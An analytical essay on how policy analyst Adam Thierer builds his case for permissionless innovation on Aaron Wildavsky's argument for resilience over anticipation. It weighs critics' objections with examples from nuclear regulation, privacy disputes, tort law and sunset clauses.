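# Adam Thierer's use of Aaron Wildavsky's case for resilience over anticipation

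## Wildavsky's argument and how Thierer came to use it

Adam Thierer is a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. He was previously a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. He wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, expanded edition 2016) and *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020). Thierer holds that societies become safer when people try new technologies and correct what goes wrong, and that requiring proof of safety in advance tends to make them less safe. He takes the core of this argument, its theory of risk, from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993), who taught at Berkeley and set it out in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Thierer also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the writer Virginia Postrel.

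Thierer sorts attitudes to technology by whether people think inventors should need officials' approval before releasing something new. Those who think so follow what he calls the precautionary principle, the belief that governments should restrict an innovation until its developers prove that it will not cause any harm to people, cultural norms or traditions. Under the opposite default, permissionless innovation, anyone may try a new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and society deals with any other problems later. This shifts the burden of proof from the inventor to the would-be regulator.

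This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, but there are milder ones. In an article for Econlib, Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky quote the one that San Francisco made law in 2003. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it bars the city from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone protective measures. Officials may therefore act early, but no inventor has to prove that a product is harmless. The Wildavskys object to this version too, because it lets regulators ignore whether the regulation itself will harm health. Still, most of the case against demanding proof of safety applies much more directly to Thierer's version than to San Francisco's.

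### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky defines the two strategies in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the 1988 book. Anticipation is control "by a central mind" that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, learn from them, and recover. In his examples, forbidding the sale of a drug is anticipation, while an inventive drug industry that can produce new treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience, even though nobody in it knows which disease will come next.

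The strategies differ in their approach to mistakes. Under trial and error, people try things, mostly on a small scale, and use the failures to do better. Wildavsky used "trial without error" to mean the demand that nobody try anything until they know it is safe. He was already attacking that demand in a letter to *American Scientist* dated April 1, 1979, days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the first models of any machine are rarely reliable and that people remove the faults through experience, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, since someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another, and he thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

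In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) identifies three premises behind Wildavsky's theory. One, the "principle of uncertainty", is that nobody can ever be certain of the consequences. Another, the "axiom of connectedness", is that safety and harm come mixed together in the same acts and objects. Wildavsky's illustration, as retold in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, was jogging, which is risky but tends to reduce the health risks people face. Banning jogging because of its dangers would also remove its protection. Wildavsky therefore wanted policymakers to ask whether an activity had a net benefit, rather than whether it did no harm, a test that jogging and nearly everything else worth doing would fail.

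The third premise, the "rule of sacrifice", is the least intuitive. Wildavsky claims that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail, because a system whose parts are shielded loses its ability to adapt. His model is competing firms, where some fail, others learn from the failures, and the economy carries on. Backup parts in a machine divide risk in a similar way. But Wildavsky adds the condition that the failure of one part must not bring down its backups, and Short considers this condition critical. In large, tightly coupled systems, which the sociologist Charles Perrow studied, one failure can set off others until no system is left to benefit from the lesson.

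### Why wealth counts as protection

The Wildavskys explain in their Econlib article that effective anticipation requires detailed knowledge of what will happen, how likely it is, when it will come, and how to stop it without making matters worse. Resilience requires less prediction and depends on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and working organizations, which people can apply to problems they never foresaw. A defense built against one predicted danger may be worth very little if a different danger turns up, and the money spent on it can't be recovered. In the 1979 letter Wildavsky wrote that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tried to guard against all of them would use up the resources it needs to deal with the one that happens anyway.

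His historical evidence is that wealth and safety grew together. Wildavsky (1980) writes in *Richer is Safer* that from 1870 to 1970 every increase in industrialization and wealth "except possibly at the ..." came with a matching increase in safety from accident and disease. The Econlib article reports that in the United States, infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 babies in 1900 to 7 per 1,000 by 2002.

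How much of that is due to wealth is harder to say. In a review of *Searching for Safety* that was favorable and professed no major disagreement, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory accepts that richer is safer on average but doubts that this holds at the margin, where policymakers make their choices (Katzman, 1988). Relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthy Nevada, and American infant mortality was above that of most industrialized countries. Past a certain level, wealth also brings stress, alcohol and desk jobs. Wildavsky concedes some of this with his own "except possibly." So the argument is strongest for poor countries, and weaker as a reason for a rich one to forgo a particular safety rule because of its cost.

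### Safety devices in nuclear plants

The book's best-developed case is American nuclear power, the subject of a chapter Wildavsky wrote with the sociologist Elizabeth Nichols. A shorter version, *Nuclear Power Regulation* (Nichols and Wildavsky, 1987), argues that adding a safety device to a reactor may often not make it safer, because each new device interacts with everything already there.

One example is the snubber, a device that anchors a nuclear plant's pipes to the reactor building and damps their vibration in an earthquake. Regulators kept asking for more of them. An inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, complained to Nichols and Wildavsky that four snubbers had become 4,000 or 5,000. Pipes held that tightly are under more stress in normal operation than flexible ones. Operators start and stop reactors far more often than earthquakes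 occur, and each time the piping changes temperature by hundreds of degrees centigrade. Snubbers can also fail. Workers have to remove them for inspection and reinstall them, risking misalignment each time. In cramped older plants, the extra hours can expose workers to more radiation.

Hydrogen posed a similar problem. An overheating reactor core can give off large amounts of the gas, which may burn or explode inside the containment building. One remedy is to fill the building with nitrogen, since hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen. When the commission's staff insisted on this at a plant in Vermont, the utility objected that its workers would need breathing apparatus to enter, and would have to work in heat and humidity among equipment that could snag their air lines. Nichols and Wildavsky conclude that people would inspect such a building less thoroughly, which would raise the risk of a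 serious accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority rejected nitrogen at its Sequoyah plant and instead installed igniters to burn off the hydrogen as it formed.

These examples show how a precaution can do harm, but not that the precautions did more harm than good overall. Nichols and Wildavsky write that no one knows how safe the policy of adding devices had left the plants. They also grant that adding devices is not always unsafe and that regulators should pay attention to individual parts.

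Another difficulty is that the chapter, though good evidence for the axiom of connectedness, is weaker evidence that resilience beats anticipation. In several of its examples, somebody foresaw the side effect. Anticipation worked well at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, where the utility offered to test its emergency diesel generators by idling them whenever the power grid was on alert. The commission's staff worked out that idling could impair the engines in a real emergency and decided not to require the test. Nichols and Wildavsky recommend fewer detailed specifications and more general performance standards, but a performance standard is still a rule that someone sets before anything has gone wrong.

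### When Wildavsky prefers anticipation

According to the publisher's summary of the book, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he calls resilience "usually" the better strategy. In the chapter on anticipation and resilience, he writes that resilience is inferior only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated."

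Short reduces the conditions to two variables, how well people can predict the change and how much they know about what to do. When both are high, Wildavsky prefers anticipation. A town whose river floods every spring, and whose engineers know how high a levee has to be, should build the levee. When both are low, he prefers resilience. If people can see a danger coming but don't know how to counter it, or know the remedy but can't predict the danger, he still advises more resilience and less anticipation. His reasons are that preventive measures taken on partial knowledge may do more harm than good, and that they use up resources that would have improved health and safety elsewhere.

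Wildavsky put the limits differently in earlier writings. In the 1979 letter, he describes the choice as a matter of balance and warns that leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response." He wanted society to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. On energy, he was content to let nuclear power compete, but said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry, because a country with several sources of power can survive a nasty surprise in one.

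A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society that trusted its institutions so little, or whose surroundings seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in that position would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

In 1988 Wildavsky asks how much people know about a danger, whereas in 1978 he and Weiner ask whether people could recover from it. For most dangers the two tests lead to much the same choice. They conflict when a danger is both poorly understood and irreversible, because the 1988 test then favors resilience and the 1978 test favors anticipation.

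Wildavsky argued in the letter against erring on the side of caution. A risk assessment, he said, already weighs the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be, so adding extra caution at the end counts the severity twice. That seems right when someone can estimate the probability, but it helps much less when no one can, which his own principle of uncertainty implies will be common. Short makes a related point using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks, which people can calculate and insure against, and uncertainty, which they can't. Short observes that most serious disputes about new technology involve a great deal of uncertainty.

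### What the reviewers disputed

Short accepts that people have to take some early risks to gain long-term safety. But he rejects Wildavsky's inference that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that people live longer partly because of such discoveries. Governments also monitored public health extensively, and might not have done so had they been as passive as Wildavsky's preferences would seem to allow. If that is right, some of the progress that Wildavsky credits to trial and error came from anticipation. The effects of the two can't be separated in the historical record, because rich countries did both.

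Short's other main complaint is about fairness. The rule of sacrifice is more attractive for society as a whole than for the people harmed by someone else's experiment, who will find little comfort in vague benefits that go mostly to others. Wildavsky admitted, and by Short's account even insisted, that his argument favors the aggregate. He had a reply of sorts in the 1979 letter, where he says the real question is who will bear which risks, since refusing a technology also puts risks on somebody. If a country pays extra for alternatives to nuclear power, the poor are hurt first. This shows that caution isn't automatically the fair choice, but it doesn't explain why the loss should fall on the particular person who is injured.

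Both reviewers disagree with Wildavsky about compensation. Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, seems to fit a strategy of resilience because it acts after the harm, but Wildavsky thought American courts had made it work like regulation. They had replaced negligence with strict liability, under which a producer pays whether or not it was careless, and firms held back useful products for fear of lawsuits. Katzman finds this attack surprising. He considers spreading the cost of accidents an important form of resilience, and thinks a system that pays victims, however arbitrarily, may make people readier to accept new technology. Short doubts that the older tort law worked well, and notes that it has not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to appear. He also thinks Wildavsky was too trusting about motives, because learning from an error requires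 someone to report it, and companies, unions and governments have all had short-term reasons to keep quiet.

### Thierer's debt to the book

In a comment on the Progress Forum, Thierer recommends two of Wildavsky's books to another user: *Risk and Culture*, which Wildavsky wrote with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, and *Searching for Safety*, which Thierer says inspired his own *Permissionless Innovation*. He then copies out a passage on trial without error, which he says he has probably quoted in more of his work than anything else he can think of.

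Wildavsky opens the passage by arguing that if "you can do nothing without knowing first how it will turn out", you can't do anything. He then describes an indirect effect. When trying new things becomes more expensive, people depart less often from past practice, and this can itself be dangerous, because existing hazards go on hurting people whom repeated trials might have helped. The argument depends more on this second point, because the first is nearly a truism and defeats only an absolute demand for foresight, which few regulators make. In the 1979 version Wildavsky had been a little more careful and concluded only that you could do nothing *new*. The point about existing hazards applies to any rule that slows experiments down, including moderate ones, although how strongly depends on how much harm the old hazards do and how likely the new thing is to reduce it.

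Thierer widens Wildavsky's argument. Wildavsky focuses mainly on how excessive caution harms health and safety, because those are what advocates of caution want to protect. Thierer's list of the harms of precautionary policy includes fewer services, lower-quality goods, higher prices, slower growth and a lower standard of living. His leading example is the Internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. He argues that nobody could see what that restriction was preventing until its removal in the early 1990s let online commerce take off. The example fairly illustrates a hidden loss, but the loss is in prosperity, and it bears on safety only through Wildavsky's claim that richer is safer.

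Thierer also changes the exception. Wildavsky would have society anticipate a danger when people can predict it and know how to counter it. Thierer would allow restriction when there is a compelling case that serious harm will otherwise follow, and he requires those who want the restriction to make that case. A grave danger that nobody yet understands well is unlikely to meet either standard. In the same comment, Thierer mentions that his next book will extend Wildavsky's framework to the risks of AI.

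## Why Thierer distrusts foresight

Wildavsky objected to trial without error because nobody can know beforehand how a trial will turn out. Thierer applies this to modern technology in *Permissionless Innovation*, and his case there against precautionary regulation has five steps:

1. Nobody, regulators included, can foresee how people will end up using a new technology.
2. An innovator therefore cannot prove beforehand that it will do no harm.
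3. A rule that demands such proof stops the trial, so people never learn what it would have taught them.
4. Existing hazards that the new technology might have reduced go on hurting people.
5. Precaution therefore has victims of its own, and policymakers have to count them.

Thierer collects failed predictions to show how poor foresight is. In December 2006 the head of Palm, then a leading maker of smartphones, said computer companies were not going to "just walk in" to the business. Apple introduced the iPhone the next month. In 2007 a *Guardian* columnist asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly on social networking. News Corp., which had paid $580 million for the site in 2005, sold it for $35 million in 2011.

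In 2013 Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, told companies not to collect or keep personal information without an identified purpose. Thierer replies that translation tools, traffic services and spell-checkers often came from people finding new uses for data that companies already had. A rule like Ramirez's would require companies to identify such uses before anyone had discovered them.

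The people who misjudged the iPhone and MySpace were executives and journalists, though, so those examples don't show that regulators predict worse than anyone else. But a regulator's mistake can have worse consequences. When the head of Palm was wrong about Apple, customers could still buy an iPhone. A licensing agency with the same opinion could have kept the phone off the market, and nobody would have found out that the agency was wrong.

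If nobody can predict how people will use a technology, nobody can know whether its benefits will exceed its harms. Thierer concedes that no one can forecast whether a particular innovation will succeed. He relies instead on history, arguing that the upsides of innovation "almost always outweigh" the downsides and that people have proved resilient. This is also a forecast, because it applies the record of past technologies to future ones. It is reasonable when a new technology resembles earlier ones, but gets weaker the more the technology differs from them.

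The claim that nobody can prove the absence of harm comes mostly from Wildavsky. Thierer supports it by citing Henk van den Belt, who wrote in *Plant Physiology* in 2003 that consistent use of the precautionary principle would stifle all innovation, because a risk-free world "is not a real option." Thierer also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on what the principle means, but Sunstein's definition is milder than Thierer's. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein describes the central idea as guarding against potential harms even when the causes are unclear and the harm may never come. This version, like San Francisco's law, lets regulators act early without asking anyone to prove a negative, so the impossibility of such proof does not count against it.

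Sunstein matters more at the end of the argument, where Thierer quotes him on "tradeoff neglect", people's tendency to focus on one risk and overlook how the remedy affects other risks, and on the folly of averting one catastrophe by risking another. Sunstein made the second point as a proviso to his "anti-catastrophe principle", which favors precaution against the worst outcomes. His proviso is a good reason to count the people precaution harms, but it doesn't show that they outnumber the people precaution saves.

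Thierer counts patients among the victims. He argues that slow and costly reviews by the Food and Drug Administration will deprive Americans of life-saving drugs and devices, and he quotes a venture capitalist who has never backed a company that needed the agency's approval. This is decent evidence that some trials never happen, but it doesn't show how many patients would have lived or how many the reviews protected.

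### What Hayek adds

Wildavsky's work alone could almost support the five steps. Hayek adds a reason why foresight fails even for intelligent, well-funded officials. The relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and some of it doesn't exist until somebody tries something.

The passages that Thierer quotes come from *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where Hayek writes that people rarely know which of them knows best, and therefore trust the competing efforts of many to produce "what we shall want when we see it." This is a stronger claim than that knowledge is scattered, because an agency with enough staff and computers might gather scattered knowledge but could not gather preferences that people will form only after using something.

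These quotations take up little of the 2016 edition. One opens the book, and the others come in the conclusion, which is more about freedom and progress than about risk. Wildavsky's line about being unable to do anything, by contrast, appears twice in the chapters that make the case. Thierer relies on more recent writers to apply Hayek's point to policy. Maureen Ohlhausen, then a commissioner at the FTC, argues that regulators can't collect all the information they need because it is widely distributed, expensive to gather and soon out of date. The economist Lynne Kiesling writes that neither entrepreneurs nor policymakers can know in advance which products consumers will buy, or at what prices.

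Kiesling is writing about what people want, which sales figures show fairly quickly. They show much less about whether a product is hurting its buyers, who may not notice the harm, or may notice it years later and never connect it with the product. An agency that collects accident reports or tracks illness can know something that no individual buyer knows. Hayek's argument therefore explains how a society discovers useful things better than how it discovers dangerous ones.

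### Postrel on mistakes and on the people who fear them

Thierer takes a view of mistakes from Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). In her account of dynamism, progress is decentralized and evolutionary, and mistakes are "correctable by-products of experimentation."

Thierer's argument depends heavily on mistakes being "correctable". Thomas Edison, his model of learning from failure, could fail 10,000 times to make a lightbulb because each failure used up only some time and material. Some mistakes are like that, but whether a given technology will produce mistakes of that kind depends on the technology, not on people's attitude to change.

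Postrel also divides people who favor stasis into reactionaries, whose central value is stability, and technocrats, whose central value is control. Reactionaries want to restore or preserve the past, while technocrats accept change as long as somebody directs it according to a plan. Thierer repeats this distinction but then largely drops it. He titles the chapter on both groups "Saving Progress from the Technocrats", calls the precautionary principle the technocrat's tool, and argues that the groups' goals matter less than their shared wish for control.

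This makes his opponents look more alike than they are. A reactionary may dislike a new technology whatever the tests show, while a technocrat who would license it once it passed a test may well want it to succeed. The complaint that cautious people can't let go of the past applies to the reactionary, but not to an engineer who wants to see the test results first.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an old hazard kills 100 people a year. A new technology would replace it completely, but would kill 120 people in its first year. As people find and fix its faults, deaths would fall by 20 percent a year, to 96, 77, 61 and 49 over the next four years.

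| What happens | Deaths over five years |
|---|---|
| The old hazard continues | 500 |
| The new technology replaces it and improves | about 403 |
| Officials ban the new technology after one year | 520 |
| The new technology replaces it and never improves | 600 |
| The new technology improves, but has a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 | about 903 expected |

By the end of the third year, the new technology has killed 293 people, while the old hazard would have killed 300. The example fits Thierer's call for patience well, because officials who banned the technology after seeing 20 extra deaths in the first year would end up with more deaths than if they had never allowed it, and many more than if they had waited.

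The result depends on the rate of improvement. At about 9 percent a year, the new technology does as much harm as the old hazard, and at any lower rate it does more. Deaths fall only if somebody notices them, traces them to the technology, knows how to fix the fault and has a reason to fix it. If the technology caused a slow cancer, there might be no deaths in the first five years, and nobody would start correcting the fault until millions of people had used it. Noticing the deaths also doesn't help much if nobody can tell which product caused them, or if its maker gains more by keeping quiet. Trials therefore need liability or some other remedy alongside them.

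Errors also have to be limited in size. The accident in the last row adds 100 expected deaths a year, or 500 over the five years. But there is a 95 percent chance that it won't happen in that time, and the record will then look exactly like the good one, with 403 deaths and the number falling. People would conclude from experience that the technology was safe. Even a 0.2 percent yearly chance of the accident would cancel the whole gain from switching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues the extreme case, in which the accident leaves nobody to learn from it.

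Thierer would allow some precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harms, but he also says that precaution generally doesn't make sense against "highly improbable" harms. The accident here is both catastrophic and, in any one year, improbable. The benefit-cost analysis he recommends would fully account for it if someone could estimate the 1 percent. If foresight is as poor as he says, probably nobody could. But leaving the accident out because nobody has an estimate has the same effect as setting its probability at zero.

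### Gmail, the telephone and caller ID

Thierer turns to history for evidence that people learn to live with new technologies. He describes eight information technologies, from the telegraph to smartphone location services, and finds a familiar cycle of resistance, gradual adaptation and acceptance.

The telephone was so strange at first that the earliest phone book, published in 1878, included instructions to answer with "Ahoy" and finish with "That is all." When caller ID raised privacy concerns in the 1990s, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other advocates wanted federal regulators to make phone companies hide callers' numbers by default. Caller ID is now routine. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates objected that it showed advertisements matched to words in users' emails. By the summer of 2012, Google reported that Gmail had 425 million active users.

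These cases are good evidence that early discomfort poorly predicts what people will think later. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because they mostly concern privacy and customs, such as how to end a phone call. The caller ID case isn't evidence about bans at all, since the advocates were arguing about a default setting.

Gmail raises a further problem. In the invented example the technology got safer, but with Gmail, by Thierer's own account, users adapted their expectations of privacy in exchange for free service, generous storage and better search. Whether that counts as learning or resignation depends on whether one considers the ad targeting harmful. Gmail's popularity doesn't settle the question, because people also keep using things that hurt them.

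Thierer also chose all eight technologies after they had succeeded. A list of everything that alarmed people in, say, 1900, made without knowing the outcomes, would probably include some cases where the critics were right. Asbestos won wide acceptance too, and its diseases take decades to appear. We can't judge from eight successes how often alarm is mistaken, because we would also need to know how often it was justified.

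In one of the cases, the alarm was part of the adaptation. When cameras spread in the late nineteenth century, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis decried public photography and called for regulation in "The Right to Privacy" (1890). Thierer calls it the most important essay ever written on privacy law, but in his account, norms and etiquette adapted to the camera. American courts later developed privacy torts largely from that essay, and Thierer recommends those torts as a remedy for the misuse of wearable devices and drones. He accepts that muddling through "isn't always neat or pretty" and sometimes involves legal remedies.

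### Fear and the charge of Luddism

Thierer thinks that people lack the knowledge to predict and that fear distorts the predictions they make. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially to young people's use of it. He finds the same pattern of argument behind many technopanics. Someone describes a frightening situation, says that a certain action will cause it, and concludes that the action must stop.

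Thierer's example is the claim that violent video games make children violent. He answers that the evidence for a link is disputed, that other things in a violent child's life may explain the behavior, and that children react differently to the same game. He adds that even if some games harm some children, it doesn't follow that government should restrict them, because adults can screen what children see or teach them about it. These are reasonable objections to raise against any proposed precaution, and its defenders can try to answer them with evidence.

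Thierer's strongest example is the alarm of 2005 and 2006 about sexual predators on MySpace and Facebook. A bill to bar social networking sites from schools and libraries won 410 votes in the House of Representatives before dying in the Senate. Thierer cites the journalist Dan Gardner, who reports that earlier, unfounded statistics put the number of kidnapped American children at 50,000 to 75,000 a year. The kidnappings people had in mind, in which a stranger or slight acquaintance takes a child to keep, kill or ransom, came to about 115. Kidnappings can be counted, and a better count showed that the danger was much smaller than people feared. But regulators can improve their measurements too, and children can meet other harms online.

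Rosner and Bakir objected in 2021 that this sort of discourse paints precaution as Luddism. Plenty in Thierer's writing supports them. The 2013 article lists "Soft Ludditism" among the reasons for pessimism about the Internet, along with nostalgia and elitist attitudes, and in his book Thierer complains of "Chicken Little–ism." Explaining why people are afraid doesn't show that their fear is unfounded, and a reader who accepts the psychological explanation may never ask about the hazard itself.

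Thierer's best answer is that his argument doesn't depend on the psychology. A perfectly calm regulator would still lack the knowledge that Hayek describes. Thierer also warns against dismissing every argument for precaution, and tells his own side that a "just-get-over-it" attitude can be "downright insulting." He thinks precaution may be wise when families, businesses or other groups adopt it for themselves, but he objects when officials impose it on everyone. That is a good reply when people bear the risks they take, but it doesn't answer Short's complaint about people harmed by someone else's experiment.

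## From resilience to policy

A legislator can't decide what to do about drones or social networks from distrust of foresight alone, so Thierer set out a "risk response continuum" in his 2013 article on technopanics. It ranks the ways a society can respond to a risky technology from most to least restrictive. He used it again in *Permissionless Innovation*.

| Response | What it involves | Tools |
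|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Removing the risk by suppressing the technology | Product bans, censorship, suppression of information |
| Anticipatory regulation | Controlling the risk beforehand, short of a ban | Licenses and permits, administrative mandates, restrictive defaults, industry guidance |
| Resiliency | Preparing people to deal with the risk | Education and media literacy, labeling and transparency, user empowerment, self-regulation |
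| Adaptation | Learning to live with the risk | Experiments and experience, coping, social norms and pressure |

Thierer describes prohibition and anticipatory regulation as top-down and precautionary, and resiliency and adaptation as bottom-up. He wants society to try the bottom-up responses before considering the top-down ones.

### Hammers and uranium

Thierer uses hammers to illustrate one end of the scale. People injure their fingers with hammers and occasionally kill with them, yet governments don't license hammers or require buyers to take a course. They let people adapt to the risks, as they do with knives, saws and rope. Thierer puts uranium at the other end, accepting that prohibition may be right because unrestricted use could cause catastrophic destruction. In the book, he adds bazookas as another example at that end.

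Hammers and uranium are both easy cases. A hammer hurts few people at a time, the injuries are immediate, and their cause is clear. Uranium's dangers are already well known, so Wildavsky would have chosen anticipation too, though even uranium isn't completely prohibited, since utilities use it as reactor fuel under license. A new technology is harder because people don't yet know whether it is more like a hammer or uranium. Thierer grants that hammers and uranium are extremes, and that most disputes are between anticipatory regulation and resiliency.

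### What changed from Wildavsky

Thierer did not get his four responses simply by splitting each of Wildavsky's two strategies in half. Wildavsky thought that trial and error built resilience, and Thierer quotes him saying that it leads to "increased resilience in general." But Thierer's continuum puts trial and error under adaptation. Resiliency there is mostly what schools, companies and agencies do to prepare people, such as teaching children to think before they click.

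Thierer's own example of resiliency is hard to separate from adaptation. He describes playgrounds where administrators afraid of injuries and lawsuits have taken out the jungle gyms. He cites the psychologist Ellen Sandseter, who thinks children should meet such risks early and master them gradually. He also cites a newspaper report of studies in which children hurt in a fall before age nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers, though this may simply be because bolder children climb and fall more. The children in this example learn by climbing and sometimes falling, not from labels or teaching, so on Thierer's scale this is adaptation.

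Thierer's finer division gives policymakers more options. Wildavsky offered legislators fairly little between preventing a danger and building the general capacity to cope with it. Thierer can suggest a school course, a label or a privacy setting, all of which are cheap and easy to reverse. In his book he points to OnGuard Online, a site that the Federal Trade Commission runs with more than a dozen other agencies to teach people about online threats. He also separates licenses from bans, while Wildavsky counted both as anticipation.

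None of the tools in Thierer's resiliency category provides the general capacity to handle surprises that Wildavsky saw in an inventive drug industry. Labels and lessons deal mostly with known dangers, because somebody has to think of a hazard before printing a warning about it. In Wildavsky's terms, a warning label is closer to anticipation than to resilience. Thierer's scale mainly measures how much officials compel people, whereas Wildavsky asked whether people act before or after a danger appears. Wildavsky's doubts about prediction therefore count against a label as well as a license, although a mistaken label usually does much less harm.

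### Remedies after the fact

Thierer relies heavily on courts, although they don't appear on the continuum. When education and norms aren't enough, he generally prefers remedies that address harm after it happens (ex post) to rules that try to prevent it (ex ante).

Under tort law, nobody needs permission to sell a product, but a company that expects injured people to sue has a reason to make its products safer. Thierer quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thinks courts have generally handled new products well. Thierer is friendlier to this system than Wildavsky was. He lists strict liability, which Wildavsky attacked, among the ways the common law has dealt with accidents.

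Someone who loses a few dollars in a data breach is unlikely to sue alone. In a class action, thousands of people sue together, and the company may have to pay a large sum for many small losses. Thierer notes that such suits are common after breaches, and he thinks they discipline the company at fault and serve as a warning to others.

Property law lets owners sue trespassers, and Thierer expects judges to extend it to new kinds of intrusion as cases arise. He also cites state laws against harassment and the "Peeping Tom" laws that many states have against spying into homes. These laws mainly deter the person who misuses a device, such as a drone's operator, and do much less to influence its manufacturer.

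Contract law lets customers sue, alone or as a class, once a company breaks a promise about how it will handle their data. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. Contract law does little for people who never dealt with the company.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce it without waiting for a customer to sue. To call a practice unfair, the commission has to find that it causes substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Speculative harm doesn't count as substantial injury, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either.

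After the commission brought privacy cases against Google and Facebook, both companies agreed to change their policies and undergo audits for 20 years. Thierer points out that this required no new law. But the settlements also show how an ex post remedy can turn into supervision, since the audits are meant to prevent further violations.

Thierer makes an exception for online platforms. He defends Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields them from most lawsuits over what their users post, and would hold the users responsible instead. He calls proposals to make platforms liable "precautionary principle thinking" because they are meant to make platforms police their users. But all liability is supposed to make companies more careful beforehand, and Thierer counts that as a virtue of tort law. His better argument is that the threat of huge lawsuits might have caused sites such as Wikipedia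 and YouTube to fail. That argument is about the damage this particular liability could do, and it has little to do with whether the law acts before or after the harm.

### When the remedies fail

Marchant and Stevens (2017), legal scholars at Arizona State University, show in *Resilience* how a lawsuit can fail. They imagine a person with lung damage from breathing in carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon that many companies make or use. The victim would struggle to find out whose nanotubes did the damage. A court would almost certainly find the evidence of causation too weak, because there were no studies of the effects on human populations and only a few small animal studies with mixed results. The damage might also take decades to appear, and by then the manufacturer could be out of business and the deadline for suing could have passed.

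Each of these obstacles weakens the incentive to be careful as well as the compensation, because a company that never expects to pay gains less from taking care. A small start-up may be unable to pay even if the victim sues promptly and wins. Marchant and Stevens also give the real example of asbestos, which caused the cancer mesothelioma in hundreds of thousands of workers. Courts awarded damages, but the money couldn't make up for what the victims and their families lost, and Marchant and Stevens conclude that prevention would have been far better.

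Thierer answers doubts about the common law by saying it is centuries old and has adapted to many new technologies. He adds that companies also fear bad publicity and losing customers. The second argument is fairly convincing for a data breach that makes the news, but much less so for the nanotubes, because customers won't leave a company over an injury they don't know it caused.

Marchant and Stevens quote Wildavsky approvingly and say resilience complements permissionless innovation because it provides a backstop when problems develop. But they treat it as one of four tools, alongside risk analysis, precaution and liability, and would mix them according to the stakes. For accidents involving self-driving cars, they would rely mainly on liability, since the cars will probably make roads safer overall and the injured need compensation. For experiments that make the H5N1 flu virus more contagious,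 they put precaution first, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible.

In their account, resilience also takes planning and money before anything goes wrong. Somebody has to monitor products after they go on sale, and an agency needs the legal power to recall them. The makers of especially dangerous technologies might have to post a bond or buy insurance to fund repairs for any damage. Governments can stockpile supplies, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does with medicines. None of these measures requires knowing exactly what will happen, so they restore some of the general capacity that Thierer's category leaves out. But people can neglect these preparations. Japan's nuclear industry apparently failed to stock robots that could enter highly radioactive areas because it worried that having them would make the public think an accident was possible.

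Marchant and Stevens acknowledge that monitoring can be expensive and that a compulsory bond works like a tax on the new technology, which falls hardest on small firms. A bond that an entrepreneur must buy before selling anything is also arguably similar to a permit. Yet officials can become stricter about approving a product if they have little power over it afterwards. The Department of Agriculture loses its authority over a genetically modified crop after approving it, and Marchant and Stevens think this probably makes the department too cautious about approvals. Anyone who wants fewer permits therefore has a reason to want stronger recall powers.

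### Expiry dates and soft law

Thierer worries more about rules that outlive their usefulness. He proposes that every new technology law or regulation expire 18 months to two years after enactment unless policymakers renew it. He also wants them to review existing rules and, within the same period, repeal any they find no compelling reason to keep. He takes the interval from Moore's law, the observation that computers' processing power doubles about every 18 months.

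His cautionary example is Free World Dialup, an Internet calling service that sought approval from the Federal Communications Commission before launching. The commission took 18 months to decide that the rules for telephone companies didn't apply. Meanwhile, Skype's founders had gone ahead abroad without seeking approval, which gave them a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down.

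A sunset clause repeatedly puts the burden of proof on a rule's defenders, because the rule expires if nobody acts. Marchant and Stevens also recommend sunset clauses, but describe the usual term as five years. They report that many major federal rules take six to eight years to complete. An agency that had to repeat that process could not renew a two-year rule in time, so the sunset would amount to a repeal unless Congress stepped in or renewal was much quicker. Regular reviews are gentler. California committed to reviewing its 1990 electric-vehicle program every two years, and eventually relaxed the requirements without having to start over.

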